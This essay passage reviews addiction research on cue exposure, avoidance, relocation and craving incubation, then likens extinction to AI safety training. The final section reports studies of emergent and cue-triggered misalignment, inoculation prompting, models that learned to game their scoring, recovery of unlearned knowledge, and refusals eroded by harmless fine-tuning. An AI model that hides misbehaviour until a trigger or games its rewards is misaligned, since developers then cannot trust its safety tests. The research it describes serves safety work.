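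*Virtual Reality in Prevention and Treatment of Substance‐Related Disorders* (Glavak‐Tkalić, Šimunović and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of 20 randomized trials of virtual reality, half of them tests of exposure therapy, found a benefit on at least one outcome. This is a lenient standard, because a trial that measures five unrelated outcomes has about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the treatment does nothing. Only ten of the trials measured an outcome such as drug use or abstinence, and seven of those found an improvement.

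In one of the larger trials in that review, Pericot-Valverde and colleagues (2019) gave 102 smokers cognitive behavioral therapy and added virtual-reality exposure for half of them. Exposure reduced the craving that smoking cues produced, but the smokers who got it were no more likely to quit, so whether exposure appears to help depends on which outcome is measured.

A newer trial tested cue exposure and aversion therapy in virtual reality, both separately and together. Zhao, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality–Based Cue Exposure and Aversion Therapy for Alcohol Dependence*, randomly assigned 101 men in a Chinese hospital to four groups. All received standard care and eight virtual reality sessions over 15 days. The exposure group spent about ten minutes per session in a virtual restaurant, where they could pick up drinks while a researcher sprayed a little liquor into the air.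 The aversion group watched first-person videos of what drinking can lead to, such as vomiting, a bicycle accident or a fight with a partner. A third group did both, and the control group watched calming nature scenes.

Twenty men in each group finished, and the other 21 left the hospital early. The researchers then telephoned the men who had finished and counted any drinking as a relapse.

| Group | Assigned | Median craving, before and after (0–10) | Relapsed by 4 weeks, of those reached | Relapsed by 12 weeks, of those reached |
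|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 7.5 → 3.5 | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Exposure | 26 | 7 → 2 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Aversion | 25 | 7 → 1 | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Exposure and aversion | 25 | 7 → 1 | 4 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

After treatment, only the group that had both treatments reported significantly less craving than the control group. Relapse rates did not differ significantly between groups at either follow-up. The exposure group had fewer early relapses than the control group, but most of that difference had disappeared by 12 weeks, when 35 of the 47 men reached had drunk. If all the men whom Zhao and colleagues could not reach had also relapsed, the rate would be 80% to 90% in every group, excluding the 21 men who did not finish.

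The comparison is imperfect because the control and aversion groups also went through the virtual restaurant twice so that the researchers could track their eye movements. The researchers also reached so few men that the trial could have missed even a sizable benefit.

### When exposure did worse

The most worrying result comes from a trial with opiate users by Marissen and colleagues (2007), described in *Progress in Cue Exposure Therapy for the Treatment of Addictive Disorders* (Martin, LaRowe and Malcolm, 2010). In a residential program, 127 patients had nine one-hour sessions of either cue exposure or a placebo therapy of relaxation and emotion management. Three months after treatment, 40% of the exposure group had relapsed, compared with 13% of the placebo group. About 51% of the exposure group had dropped out, compared with 23% of the placebo group.

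The exposure sessions seemed to make patients calmer around heroin cues in the clinic. Craving fell equally in both groups, and the exposure patients sweated less in response to drug cues, a sign of lower arousal. They still did worse outside the clinic. Relapse was self-reported, and the high dropout makes the size of the difference uncertain, but this trial is hard to read as support for exposure.

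Kavanagh and colleagues (2006) studied 165 people who tended to drink when they felt low. Everyone had cognitive behavioral therapy. One group also had cue exposure, and another had cue exposure after recalling bad experiences, to practice resisting a drink in the mood that usually led to one. Fewer people stayed as the treatment became more demanding, with 74% staying in therapy alone, 60% in therapy with exposure, and 46% in therapy with exposure in a low mood. All three groups cut down on drinking, and the therapy-only group did somewhat better at first. However, patients in the exposure groups could choose to drink during sessions, so some may have absorbed less of the therapy.

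Other trials found little difference between treatments. Loeber and colleagues (2006) compared exposure to cognitive behavioral therapy in 63 hospital patients, and both groups improved. The more severely dependent patients tended to do better with exposure, perhaps because they had stronger responses to extinguish. That would also help explain the Danish result, since those patients had very little craving to begin with.

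### Is the clinic the problem?

Conklin and Tiffany blamed much of the poor record on renewal, since patients go home after treatment. To reduce it, they suggested holding exposure sessions in several places. They also suggested a reminder cue, a small, unfamiliar object that the patient sees only during exposure and later takes out just before a risky situation.

Researchers have tested both ideas in people, with mixed results. Collins and Brandon (2002) had 78 social drinkers look at, hold and sniff a beer until their urge faded. Urges grew stronger again in those who did this in one room and then went back to the room of their first test, but not in those who stayed in the same room throughout. The urges returned less strongly when the final test included a brightly colored clipboard and pencil that had been present during every exposure.

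Thewissen and colleagues (2006) taught 33 smokers a new cue for smoking. In one room, the smokers could take a puff when they saw a tray of one color but not when they saw a tray of another. In a second room, neither tray led to smoking, and the tray that had signaled a puff gradually lost its effect on craving. The effect returned when the smokers went back to the first room.

Two other experiments found no renewal. Stasiewicz and colleagues (2007) worked with 143 alcohol-dependent outpatients over four days and then tested some of them in a new room, with or without a reminder cue. MacKillop and Lisman (2008) gave 73 heavy drinkers three sessions of exposure, either all in one room or in three different rooms, and then tested them in a new room. Urges stayed low in both. MacKillop and Lisman had predicted the opposite of what they found in the one-room group, which reacted least to alcohol.

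These two results are weaker evidence against the renewal explanation than they look. The participants had learned to drink in bars and at home, but the researchers tested them in an unfamiliar laboratory room, not in a place where they used to drink. That resembles the ABC design, in which alcohol-trained rats also show weak renewal or none. Because no urges returned, the experiments also couldn't show that reminders or extra rooms prevent renewal.

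Two trials used more realistic settings for exposure, and neither produced a clear benefit. Dawe and colleagues (1993) took opiate users to places where they had bought or used drugs. The effect size was 0.08, and six of 18 patients could not complete the exposure because of safety concerns. Dawe and colleagues (2002) gave problem drinkers homework that exposed them to alcohol in various everyday settings. Eight months later, they had done no better than people who had learned techniques for controlling their drinking. However, the exposure group was allowed to drink between sessions, which may have undone some of the extinction.

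The reminder cue has worked in a laboratory with social drinkers, but not yet in a trial that measured patients' drinking or drug use. Extra contexts did not help in MacKillop and Lisman's experiment, and attempts to use real settings with patients have been disappointing. *Translation of associative learning models into extinction reminders delivered via mobile phones* (Rosenthal and Kutlu, 2014) describes a more practical form of reminder, since patients are likely to have their phones with them.

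### Extinguishing the drug taking itself

Conklin and Tiffany also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on place. Exposure therapy usually extinguishes the response to seeing a drink, but not drinking itself, because the patient never drinks without getting the effect of alcohol. They compare this to taking the lever out of a rat's cage. The rat may stop reacting to the light and the smell, but it will press again as soon as the lever returns.

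Extinguishing the action would mean letting patients take the drug without its reward, which has proved difficult. O'Brien and colleagues (1979) asked heroin users to inject either salt water or heroin while taking naltrexone, which blocks heroin's effects. The patients became so frustrated that they refused to continue after a few attempts. Naltrexone may also act as a context, so the old response could return when a patient stops taking it.

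Smokers tolerate a similar treatment more easily. McClernon and colleagues (2007) gave 20 of them low-nicotine cigarettes for four weeks, along with nicotine patches to limit withdrawal. A part of the brain involved in drug conditioning then reacted less to smoking cues, and four of the smokers stayed off cigarettes for four weeks. The study had no control group, so it's impossible to tell how many would have abstained that long with the patches alone.

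## What happens when people avoid their triggers

People who leave the places where they used drugs often do better than people who go back. But leaving changes much more than their exposure to drug cues, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from avoidance. Their response to those cues can also outlast the time away, and may grow stronger for a while.

Avoidance takes several forms. A man who crosses the street to avoid his old bar has to make that effort every time. If he clears the beer out of his refrigerator, he only has to do it once, and a drink becomes harder to get. If he moves to another city, he leaves behind the bar, his drinking friends and perhaps his job, and he may have little to resist for as long as he stays away.

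Moving away is the easiest form of avoidance to study, because people can be moved by a war, a hurricane or a researcher's random assignment, regardless of how determined they are to quit. People who choose to stay out of bars may already be more determined to quit. If they drink less, the reason could be that determination rather than the avoidance.

### Do cues lead to drug use?

Avoiding cues makes sense only if meeting them makes drug use more likely. A meta-analysis of 237 studies with 51,788 participants supports that premise. Researchers exposed people to drug cues or measured their craving or bodily reactions, then recorded later drug use. A one-unit increase in these measures went with about twice the odds of drug use or relapse (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.94 to 2.15). If 20% of a group would otherwise relapse, that odds ratio raises the figure to about 34%.

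The true link is probably weaker. Studies that find no link often go unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the odds ratio to 1.31, which would raise the 20% only to about 25%. The link was also weaker in the situations that matter most to patients. The uncorrected ratio was 2.18 when researchers measured both craving and drug use in a laboratory, but 1.47 when they did so in everyday life. It was 2.56 for drug use in general and 1.72 for relapse among people who had been abstinent.

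Most of these results are correlations. Someone with a severe addiction may both crave more and relapse more, in which case hiding the cues would do little. The best evidence that cues themselves matter comes from 34 studies that compared drug use after drug cues with drug use after neutral ones and found an odds ratio of 2.28. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from clearing alcohol out of the house, but the studies did not test whether people who do so drink less. The findings support learning to control cravings as much as they support avoiding cues, and the reviewers recommend both.

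Other people can be cues too, as the familiar warning about "people, places, and things" suggests. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which both a social cue and a light could renew cocaine seeking. The social cue mattered more, and leaving it out prevented renewal. Other animal studies have found that company reduces drug seeking, so the effect presumably depends on who is present.

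### Veterans who left heroin in Vietnam

In 1971, two US congressmen returned from Vietnam and said that 10% to 15% of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. The government began testing soldiers' urine before they flew home. Anyone who tested positive for opiates had to stay two more weeks for detoxification. The government also asked the researcher Lee Robins to find out what happened to the men afterward.

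Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, report that Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95% of them 8 to 12 months after their return and got urine samples from 92%.

In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used opiates heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After coming home, 10% used heroin and just under 1% became addicted again. These rates changed little over the next two years. At the three-year follow-up, 2% were addicted, and 5% had been addicted at some point since their return.

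Many people refused to believe this, because studies in the United States had found that more than 90% of treated heroin addicts relapsed within a year. Part of the contrast arises because using heroin once counts as a relapse but not as renewed addiction. The difference is still large, though. Even if every man who used heroin back home had been dependent in Vietnam, half of the dependent men would have stayed off it completely.

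The veterans had left behind the places where they used heroin, but they had left behind a great deal else:

| | In Vietnam | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purity of heroin | About 90% | Under 10% |
| Cost | About $6 a day | About $20 for one street bag |
| Usual way of taking it | Smoking or sniffing | Injecting |
| Social setting | A war that was winding down, far from family | Family and friends who strongly disapproved |

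Most of the men said heroin was still easy to get where they lived. When Robins asked why they had not used it, they mainly cited fear of addiction, harm to their health, arrest, and the disapproval of friends and family. Their habits had also been fairly mild. Most users in Vietnam did not take heroin every day, and most had used it for less than a year.

The men's other drug use suggests that leaving Vietnam was not enough by itself to make them give up heroin. They had also used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates there, and they kept using these at similar rates at home. If leaving the old cues were the main reason they gave up heroin, their use of the other drugs should have fallen too. This isn't conclusive, because some of the men may have used those drugs at home before the war and so returned to older cues. Hall and Weier give more weight to price, supply and disapproval.

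Coming home had the opposite effect on drinking. About one in four of the men had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam. That fell to about one in six during their service, when the army let enlisted men drink only beer. Three years after their return, more than a third had a serious alcohol problem. Some heavy drinkers seem to have switched to heroin in Vietnam and gone back to alcohol at home.

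The men most likely to use heroin after the war had used opiates or other illegal drugs heavily before it, or had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, especially by injecting. Learning theory might explain this partly by context, since men who had used opiates at home were returning to a place where they had used the drugs before, while the others were leaving one. But these men also had more severe drug problems, which alone could explain the result.

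### Prisoners who could not go home

Hurricane Katrina produced another accidental experiment when it flooded New Orleans in 2005. People leaving prison usually go back to their old neighborhoods, but many from New Orleans couldn't. *Hurricane Katrina gave former prisoners a fresh start in new cities* (Kirk, 2020) compared prisoners from the area who got out in the six months after the storm with those who got out a few years before it. Over eight years, an estimated 46% of those who moved to a different parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) went back to prison, compared with 59% of those who returned home. Moving to the next neighborhood helped much less than moving to another city or parish.

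Kirk measured imprisonment, not drug use, although the two can be closely connected. One man he interviewed, Vernon, had been to prison four times. After his third sentence he became religious, went through drug treatment and meant to change, but he relapsed in his old surroundings and went back to prison. Much the same happened after the fourth. Then the storm forced him out of New Orleans, and he has stayed away from crime and drugs since.

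Moving to a new city separates people from old cues, but also from criminal friends and familiar opportunities for crime, and it may lead to different work. Whether someone returns to prison also depends partly on police, courts and parole officers, who differ from place to place and whose work the storm disrupted.

A move may also need to come at the right time. The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015) contrasts Kirk's work with Moving to Opportunity, an earlier housing program whose results had persuaded many researchers that a new neighborhood did little to change people's lives. Release from prison could be the right time, because a person's routines have already been disrupted.

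Kirk then tested whether moving people away from home would have the same effect without a hurricane. For *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (2017), Kirk, Barnes and colleagues recruited 30 men from Maryland prisons and offered a randomly chosen group of them six months of free housing about 40 miles from their old homes. The other men got free housing in their home area in the first round of the study and none in the second.

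| Round | Offer | Men | Rearrests within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Free housing in a new area | 6 | None |
| First | Free housing in the home area | 9 | None |
| Second | Free housing in a new area | 8 | 25% |
| Second | No housing | 7 | 57% |

Only the first round isolated the effect of moving, but nobody in either group was rearrested, so it could not show an effect. In the second round, the men who did better had both a new area and free rent, and either could explain the result. The gap was also only two men against four. If the offer had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favor almost one time in four. Half of the men offered a move never took up the housing, which suggests that many people would not follow advice to relocate.

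The men who moved generally didn't end up in better-off neighborhoods. If a larger trial found a benefit under those conditions, it would more likely come from being away from the old neighborhood than from the advantages of the new one.

### Living with other people in recovery

Oxford Houses are shared homes that residents run and pay for themselves. Residents can stay as long as they like, provided they don't drink or use drugs. *Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* describes a trial in which Jason and colleagues randomly assigned people about to leave residential treatment to either an Oxford House or usual care. *Recovery housing for substance use disorder* explains that usual care meant whatever people arranged for themselves from existing services, such as outpatient treatment, self-help groups or other housing.

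| Two years later | Oxford House | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Used alcohol or drugs | 31% | 65% |
| Employed | 76% | 49% |
| Monthly income | $989 | $440 |
| Incarcerated | 3% | 9% |

This is the strongest evidence that a change of surroundings can reduce drug use, because the researchers randomly assigned the offer and measured drug use itself. The difference is also much larger than most of those in trials of cue exposure.

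But an Oxford House does more than keep drugs away from residents. It gives them a stable home and sober company, and they risk losing the home if they start using again. Residents were also more likely to have a job, which may be both a cause and a result of their sobriety. Those who stayed longer had more people in recovery among their friends and acquaintances, whereas avoidance alone would remove the old drinking companions without replacing them.

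Animal research gives some support to the idea that better living conditions can help by themselves. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues note that rats trained to take cocaine respond less after environmental enrichment, usually in larger cages with toys and other rats. These cages are separate from the chambers where the rats took the drug, so the benefit does not depend on removing drug cues during testing.

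### When people have to return

The veterans never had to go back to Vietnam, but most people in recovery eventually return to the places where they used drugs. Kirk and colleagues cite estimates from Michigan that about a third of newly released prisoners live within half a mile of their old address, and 60% live within five miles.

A stay in a hospital or prison is a kind of temporary avoidance, and its record is poor. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* gives figures from 1943 for the US public health hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Most patients were using drugs again within six months of discharge. Only 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent at that point, compared with 27% and 31% of patients who had to be there as a condition of probation or parole. Supervision after discharge may have helped the second group, but most voluntary patients also left before finishing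 treatment.

Rats start seeking a drug again when they return to the place where they earned it, even after extinction elsewhere. Staying away without any extinction protects them even less. In the Rescorla-Wagner example, the prediction in A would stay at 1, whereas extinction elsewhere lowers it to 0.75.

### Incubation of craving

Waiting can make the problem worse, because the response to drug cues sometimes grows during abstinence. Researchers call this incubation of craving. Grimm and colleagues (2001) let rats press a lever for cocaine for six hours a day over ten days, with a tone and a light accompanying each dose. The rats then went without cocaine for one to 60 days before a test in which pressing the lever produced no drug. Rats that had gone longer without cocaine pressed more, both before the tone and light came back and after.

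During the wait, the rats were away from the drug and its cues, as a person who avoided them perfectly would be. They had not gone through extinction first, which is how this differs from spontaneous recovery.

Lu and colleagues (2004) followed rats for six months after they stopped taking cocaine and found that their response to the cues peaked between one and three months, then declined. The change over time also varies with the drug and the test. According to Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues, renewal of cocaine seeking increased with time in adolescent rats, but in a methamphetamine study the effect of returning to the old place did not grow during withdrawal.

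Human studies have found something similar, though the evidence is thinner. Bedi and colleagues (2011) paid smokers to abstain for 7, 14 or 35 days and then showed them smoking cues. The cues produced more craving in smokers who had abstained for 35 days than in those who had abstained for 7, even though craving without cues had declined.

Parvaz and colleagues (2016) measured the brain's electrical response to cocaine pictures in 76 people with cocaine addiction who had been abstinent for between two days and a year. The response was larger in people at one month and six months than in people at two days or one year. People who had been abstinent longer, however, reported less craving. If that pattern holds, people may feel safer while their brains still respond strongly to the drug. But the study compared different people at each stage, and those who reach a year of abstinence may have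 had milder responses all along. The study also doesn't show that relapse becomes more likely as abstinence goes on.

### What avoidance leaves untested

A woman who has avoided bars for three months knows that she can stay out of them, but she has learned much less about what will happen when a colleague holds a farewell party in one. She also hasn't practiced getting through an urge, as she would have in cue exposure.

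Avoidance has one clear advantage over exposure, because a failed test can do harm. If a patient goes to a bar to practice resisting and ends up drinking, the bar has again been paired with alcohol, and the drink itself may set off more drinking. The heroin trial in which exposure did worse is a reason to take that risk seriously. Someone who can move permanently, or live among sober people, may have little to gain from taking it.

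None of the studies of changed surroundings compared avoidance with exposure. The closest evidence comes from trials comparing cue exposure with cognitive behavioral therapy, which usually find similar results for both. That therapy often includes advice to avoid risky situations, but it also teaches coping, so the trials don't show what the avoidance contributed. To test this directly, researchers would help one group of patients stay away from their triggers and have another group face them, with equal time from therapists and no difference in housing or income. They would also need to follow the avoidance group until those patients met their triggers again. Otherwise they could count patients as successes simply because they hadn't yet faced those triggers.

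Many effective treatments include avoiding high-risk situations, especially early in recovery, and patients can practice facing cues later. But if craving grows during early abstinence in people, as it does in rats, a patient's calm reaction to a drink in the first week doesn't reliably predict how they will react in the second month, so the practice should continue at least that long.

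## Whether safety training removes a behavior or suppresses it

Extinction leaves a drinker's old learning in place, and fine-tuning usually seems to leave a model's old behavior in place too. A model that passes ordinary safety checks can misbehave again when a prompt resembles its earlier harmful training, or after a little more training. A model can't recover what it never learned, but developers can keep dangerous facts out of a model much more easily than bad tendencies.

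The evidence includes experiments on what models know and on how they behave. The behavioral experiments are more relevant to safeguards, but the knowledge experiments usually have better controls.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without disclosing them. The models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

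Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of preventing it: mixing good examples in with the bad ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that presents the bad behavior as requested. All three greatly reduced harmful answers to ordinary questions, but some of the bad behavior came back when a prompt had something in common with the harmful training data. This is called conditional misalignment, and the fishing-trip answers in the first section were an example.

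For the mixing experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the flawed code and helpful conversations. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a way of storing text in code.

| Model | Flawed code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, coding-style prompt |
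|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested GPT-4o only with ordinary prompts would see almost nothing wrong, whether flawed code made up 20% or 90% of the training mix. Diluting the flawed code also did little to weaken GPT-4o's response to the coding-style prompt, which still produced some misalignment when only 5% of the mix was flawed.

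This resembles renewal less than it resembles a rat learning from the start that a lever delivers cocaine in one chamber and nothing in another. As in renewal, the old behavior returns with the old surroundings, but the model saw good and bad examples together, so it had no established habit for the good examples to extinguish.

Training on good examples afterwards is a better match for extinction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the flawed code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. In the original work on emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt suggested coding. After the 10,000 conversations, the rate was close to zero with ordinary prompts and 0.41% (roughly ten answers in 2,400) with the coding-style prompt. That was still about ten times the rate with ordinary prompts, and the original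 GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

This experiment has the same ABA design that fully restored drug seeking in Crombag and Shaham's rats. The model learned the bad behavior in one context, had corrective training in another and then returned to the first. But most of the bad behavior stayed suppressed under the coding prompt, even though the helpful conversations contained no coding tasks like those in the harmful data.

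More of the bad behavior came back in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues describe. The models in that study had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed their misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. The two studies used different models, bad behaviors and training methods, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much.

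### Inoculation prompting

The third method, inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from the bad examples. During training, developers pair each example with an instruction to behave badly, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model can then learn to treat the bad answer as a response to that instruction, which makes it less likely to become malicious in general. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

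Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The 90 questions all included an unusual formatting instruction. When later asked its name with that instruction, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten new models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. When the prompt was restored, the models for which inoculation had worked gave his name almost every time, far more often than the model trained without inoculation.

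Other prompts also brought back the Hitler persona, including one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied a lot between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only when models were given a prompt very similar to it.

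If a model behaves badly when told to be evil, it may just be following instructions. Bad behavior under a harmless prompt is therefore more convincing evidence. After inoculated training on flawed code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the prompt said "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) compared many prompts on smaller inoculated models to study what makes a prompt a trigger, if not its meaning. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the network's internal activity just before it began to answer and measured how similar it was to the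 activity during inoculated training.

Internal similarity was a better predictor of which prompts would bring the behavior back than similarity of wording or meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking, it scored 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. In a second test, where the behavior was writing in capital letters, internal similarity scored at least 0.90 in both models, while text similarity did not help predict the behavior's return. These correlations don't show that the internal state causes the behavior to return, but they suggest that two prompts can be the same context for a model even when they look quite different to a person.

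A version of inoculation applied earlier in training has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used prompts built around an invented word that marked the harmful material. Every tested prompt containing that word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with English synonyms often did too.

The method can still be worth using. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. The models in the study learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering, and both features seem to help. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the restored prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. For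 DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after ordinary inoculated training and 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. Some misaligned answers remained in both experiments, neither of which used reinforcement learning.

Inoculation prompting resembles what happened to the Vietnam veterans more than it resembles extinction. The model learns the behavior in a setting that users will rarely recreate, much as the soldiers used heroin in a country they then left, and nobody trains the behavior away. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an experiment that adds something closer to extinction in the original setting. Further training restores the inoculation prompt and teaches the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

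### One suppressor or several

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose why a little retraining can bring back so much. Fine-tuning may add a single mechanism that suppresses everything the developers wanted to remove, so anything that disables that mechanism brings it all back. They call the mechanism an inhibitor, the term learning researchers also use for the memory that extinction creates.

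To test the idea, they tried to make a model form several suppressors instead of one. They divided the material they wanted it to forget into three parts, A, B and C. Ordinary unlearning suppresses all three together. Layered unlearning first suppresses A while keeping B and C, then A and B while keeping C, and finally all three. The suppressor from the first stage can't cover B or C, because the model still has to do well on them.

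If this works, the model ends up with one suppressor for A, another for A and B, and a third for everything. Retraining on C should disable only the third, so A and B should stay hidden. Retraining on A should disable all three.

The first experiment used only parts A and B, with a very simple program that classified points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, retraining on B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it to only 30%. Retraining on A restored accuracy on B in both cases, as the theory predicts.

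They then used a language model and a multiple-choice test of sensitive scientific knowledge, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Suppressors that should remain after layering | Accuracy after ordinary unlearning | Accuracy after layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | Two | 43% | 26% |
| C | B | One | 39% | 34% |
| B | A | One | 41% | 31% |
| B | C | None | 46% | 50% |
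| A | B | None | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | None | 45% | 50% |

Layering clearly lowered accuracy only where a suppressor should have remained, and lowered it most where two should have. This supports the theory well, but only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the suppressors from the scores rather than finding them in the network. The protection was also limited, since accuracy on A rose to 36% when they retrained on ordinary scientific text about C instead of test questions. With a different unlearning method, the protection worked partly in both directions, so the order of the stages doesn't always matter as much as it does in the table.

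Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression inside the network. They had models unlearn facts about celebrities, then estimated how strongly each neuron pushed the model toward or away from the forgotten answer. Erasing the facts should have weakened the pushes toward the answer, but with most methods the larger change was that the pushes away from it grew stronger.

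The researchers then retrained Llama 3.2 on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose from zero to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Guessing would give about 33%, so the lower figures are not clear evidence of recovery. The researchers also designed an unlearning method that discourages new pushes away from the answer, so that the model has to weaken the original pushes toward it. With that method, accuracy after retraining reached only 15%.

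### Relearning as reacquisition

After extinction, rats that can earn alcohol again resume working for it faster than untrained rats learn to. The nearest counterpart in models is relearning, in which further training restores something a model had supposedly unlearned.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, give a harmless example. They trained a model on the Harry Potter books and related text, then had it unlearn that text. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily". They then retrained it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After this retraining, the model answered "Hermione Granger".

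This kind of retraining recovered the missing name more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. Longer extinction sometimes helps in animals too.

The match with reacquisition is loose. A rat reacquires a response by making that response and getting the reward, but this model never saw the missing name during retraining. It is as if a rat had gone back to pressing one lever because pressing another began to bring a reward. The experiment also tested knowledge of a fact, whereas reacquisition concerns a habit.

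Reacquisition also has to be faster than first learning, which requires a comparison with a learner that starts from nothing. Lee, Foote and colleagues made that comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text until their outputs were almost identical.

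When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a third network from random weights to copy the English-only model. It gave the same outputs too, but learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The results were similar in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the skills to forget.

This is the closest parallel in models to the experienced and inexperienced rats. These models answered alike and differed only in how quickly they relearned, so testing a model's answers can't tell us whether an ability is gone.

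Many unlearning methods don't even make a model answer as it would have without the unwanted data. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) used facts about invented authors to compare unlearned models with one retrained without the unwanted data. On a measure of how much two models' outputs differ, the gap was 0.7 to 1.2 for methods that suppress the unwanted answers and about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the outputs the model would otherwise have had.

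Lee and colleagues' third network suggests a way to remove an ability more thoroughly. Developers can have a model unlearn something and then train a new network to copy its outputs, a process called distillation. The copy learns the behavior that the first model still shows, without inheriting the weights that hold the hidden ability. Since training a new network is expensive, the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

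damaged weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to replace. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the network starts over. The damaged network then learns to copy the outputs it gave before the damage. More damage makes the ability harder to relearn but takes more compute to repair. At the strongest setting of this method, which has no counterpart in addiction treatment, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

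### Harmless training and spontaneous recovery

Models have no exact equivalent of spontaneous recovery, because a model's weights don't change while it is idle. The closest parallel is when a model's safeguards weaken after someone trains it for an unrelated purpose.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless instruction-following examples and tested it on harmful requests before and after. They also tested versions with extra safety training and tried LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that limits how far the weights can change.

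| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 100, with LoRA | After 5,000, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Even the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples went from never giving an unsafe answer to giving one more than half the time. LoRA prevented most of the early loss but not the later loss. Harmless data can have this effect in other settings too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school math problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than harmful data did.

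In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model kept its ability to refuse after fine-tuning. They examined the network layer by layer as it read a harmful request. The signal for refusing still grew in the later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and became stronger. Replacing the final layer's activity with that of the model before fine-tuning restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero.

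The researchers also found that starting each answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of what to refuse had survived. It is weaker evidence than the rest, because almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal.

The comparison with spontaneous recovery is loose, because in the animal experiments only time passes between extinction and the test, whereas here the weights change. All 100 training examples also showed a model doing what it was told, so they may have taught the model to comply with any request, which would be closer to reacquisition. The training was also heavy enough to do general damage, lowering the standard model's score on a broad test of knowledge from 69% to 55%.

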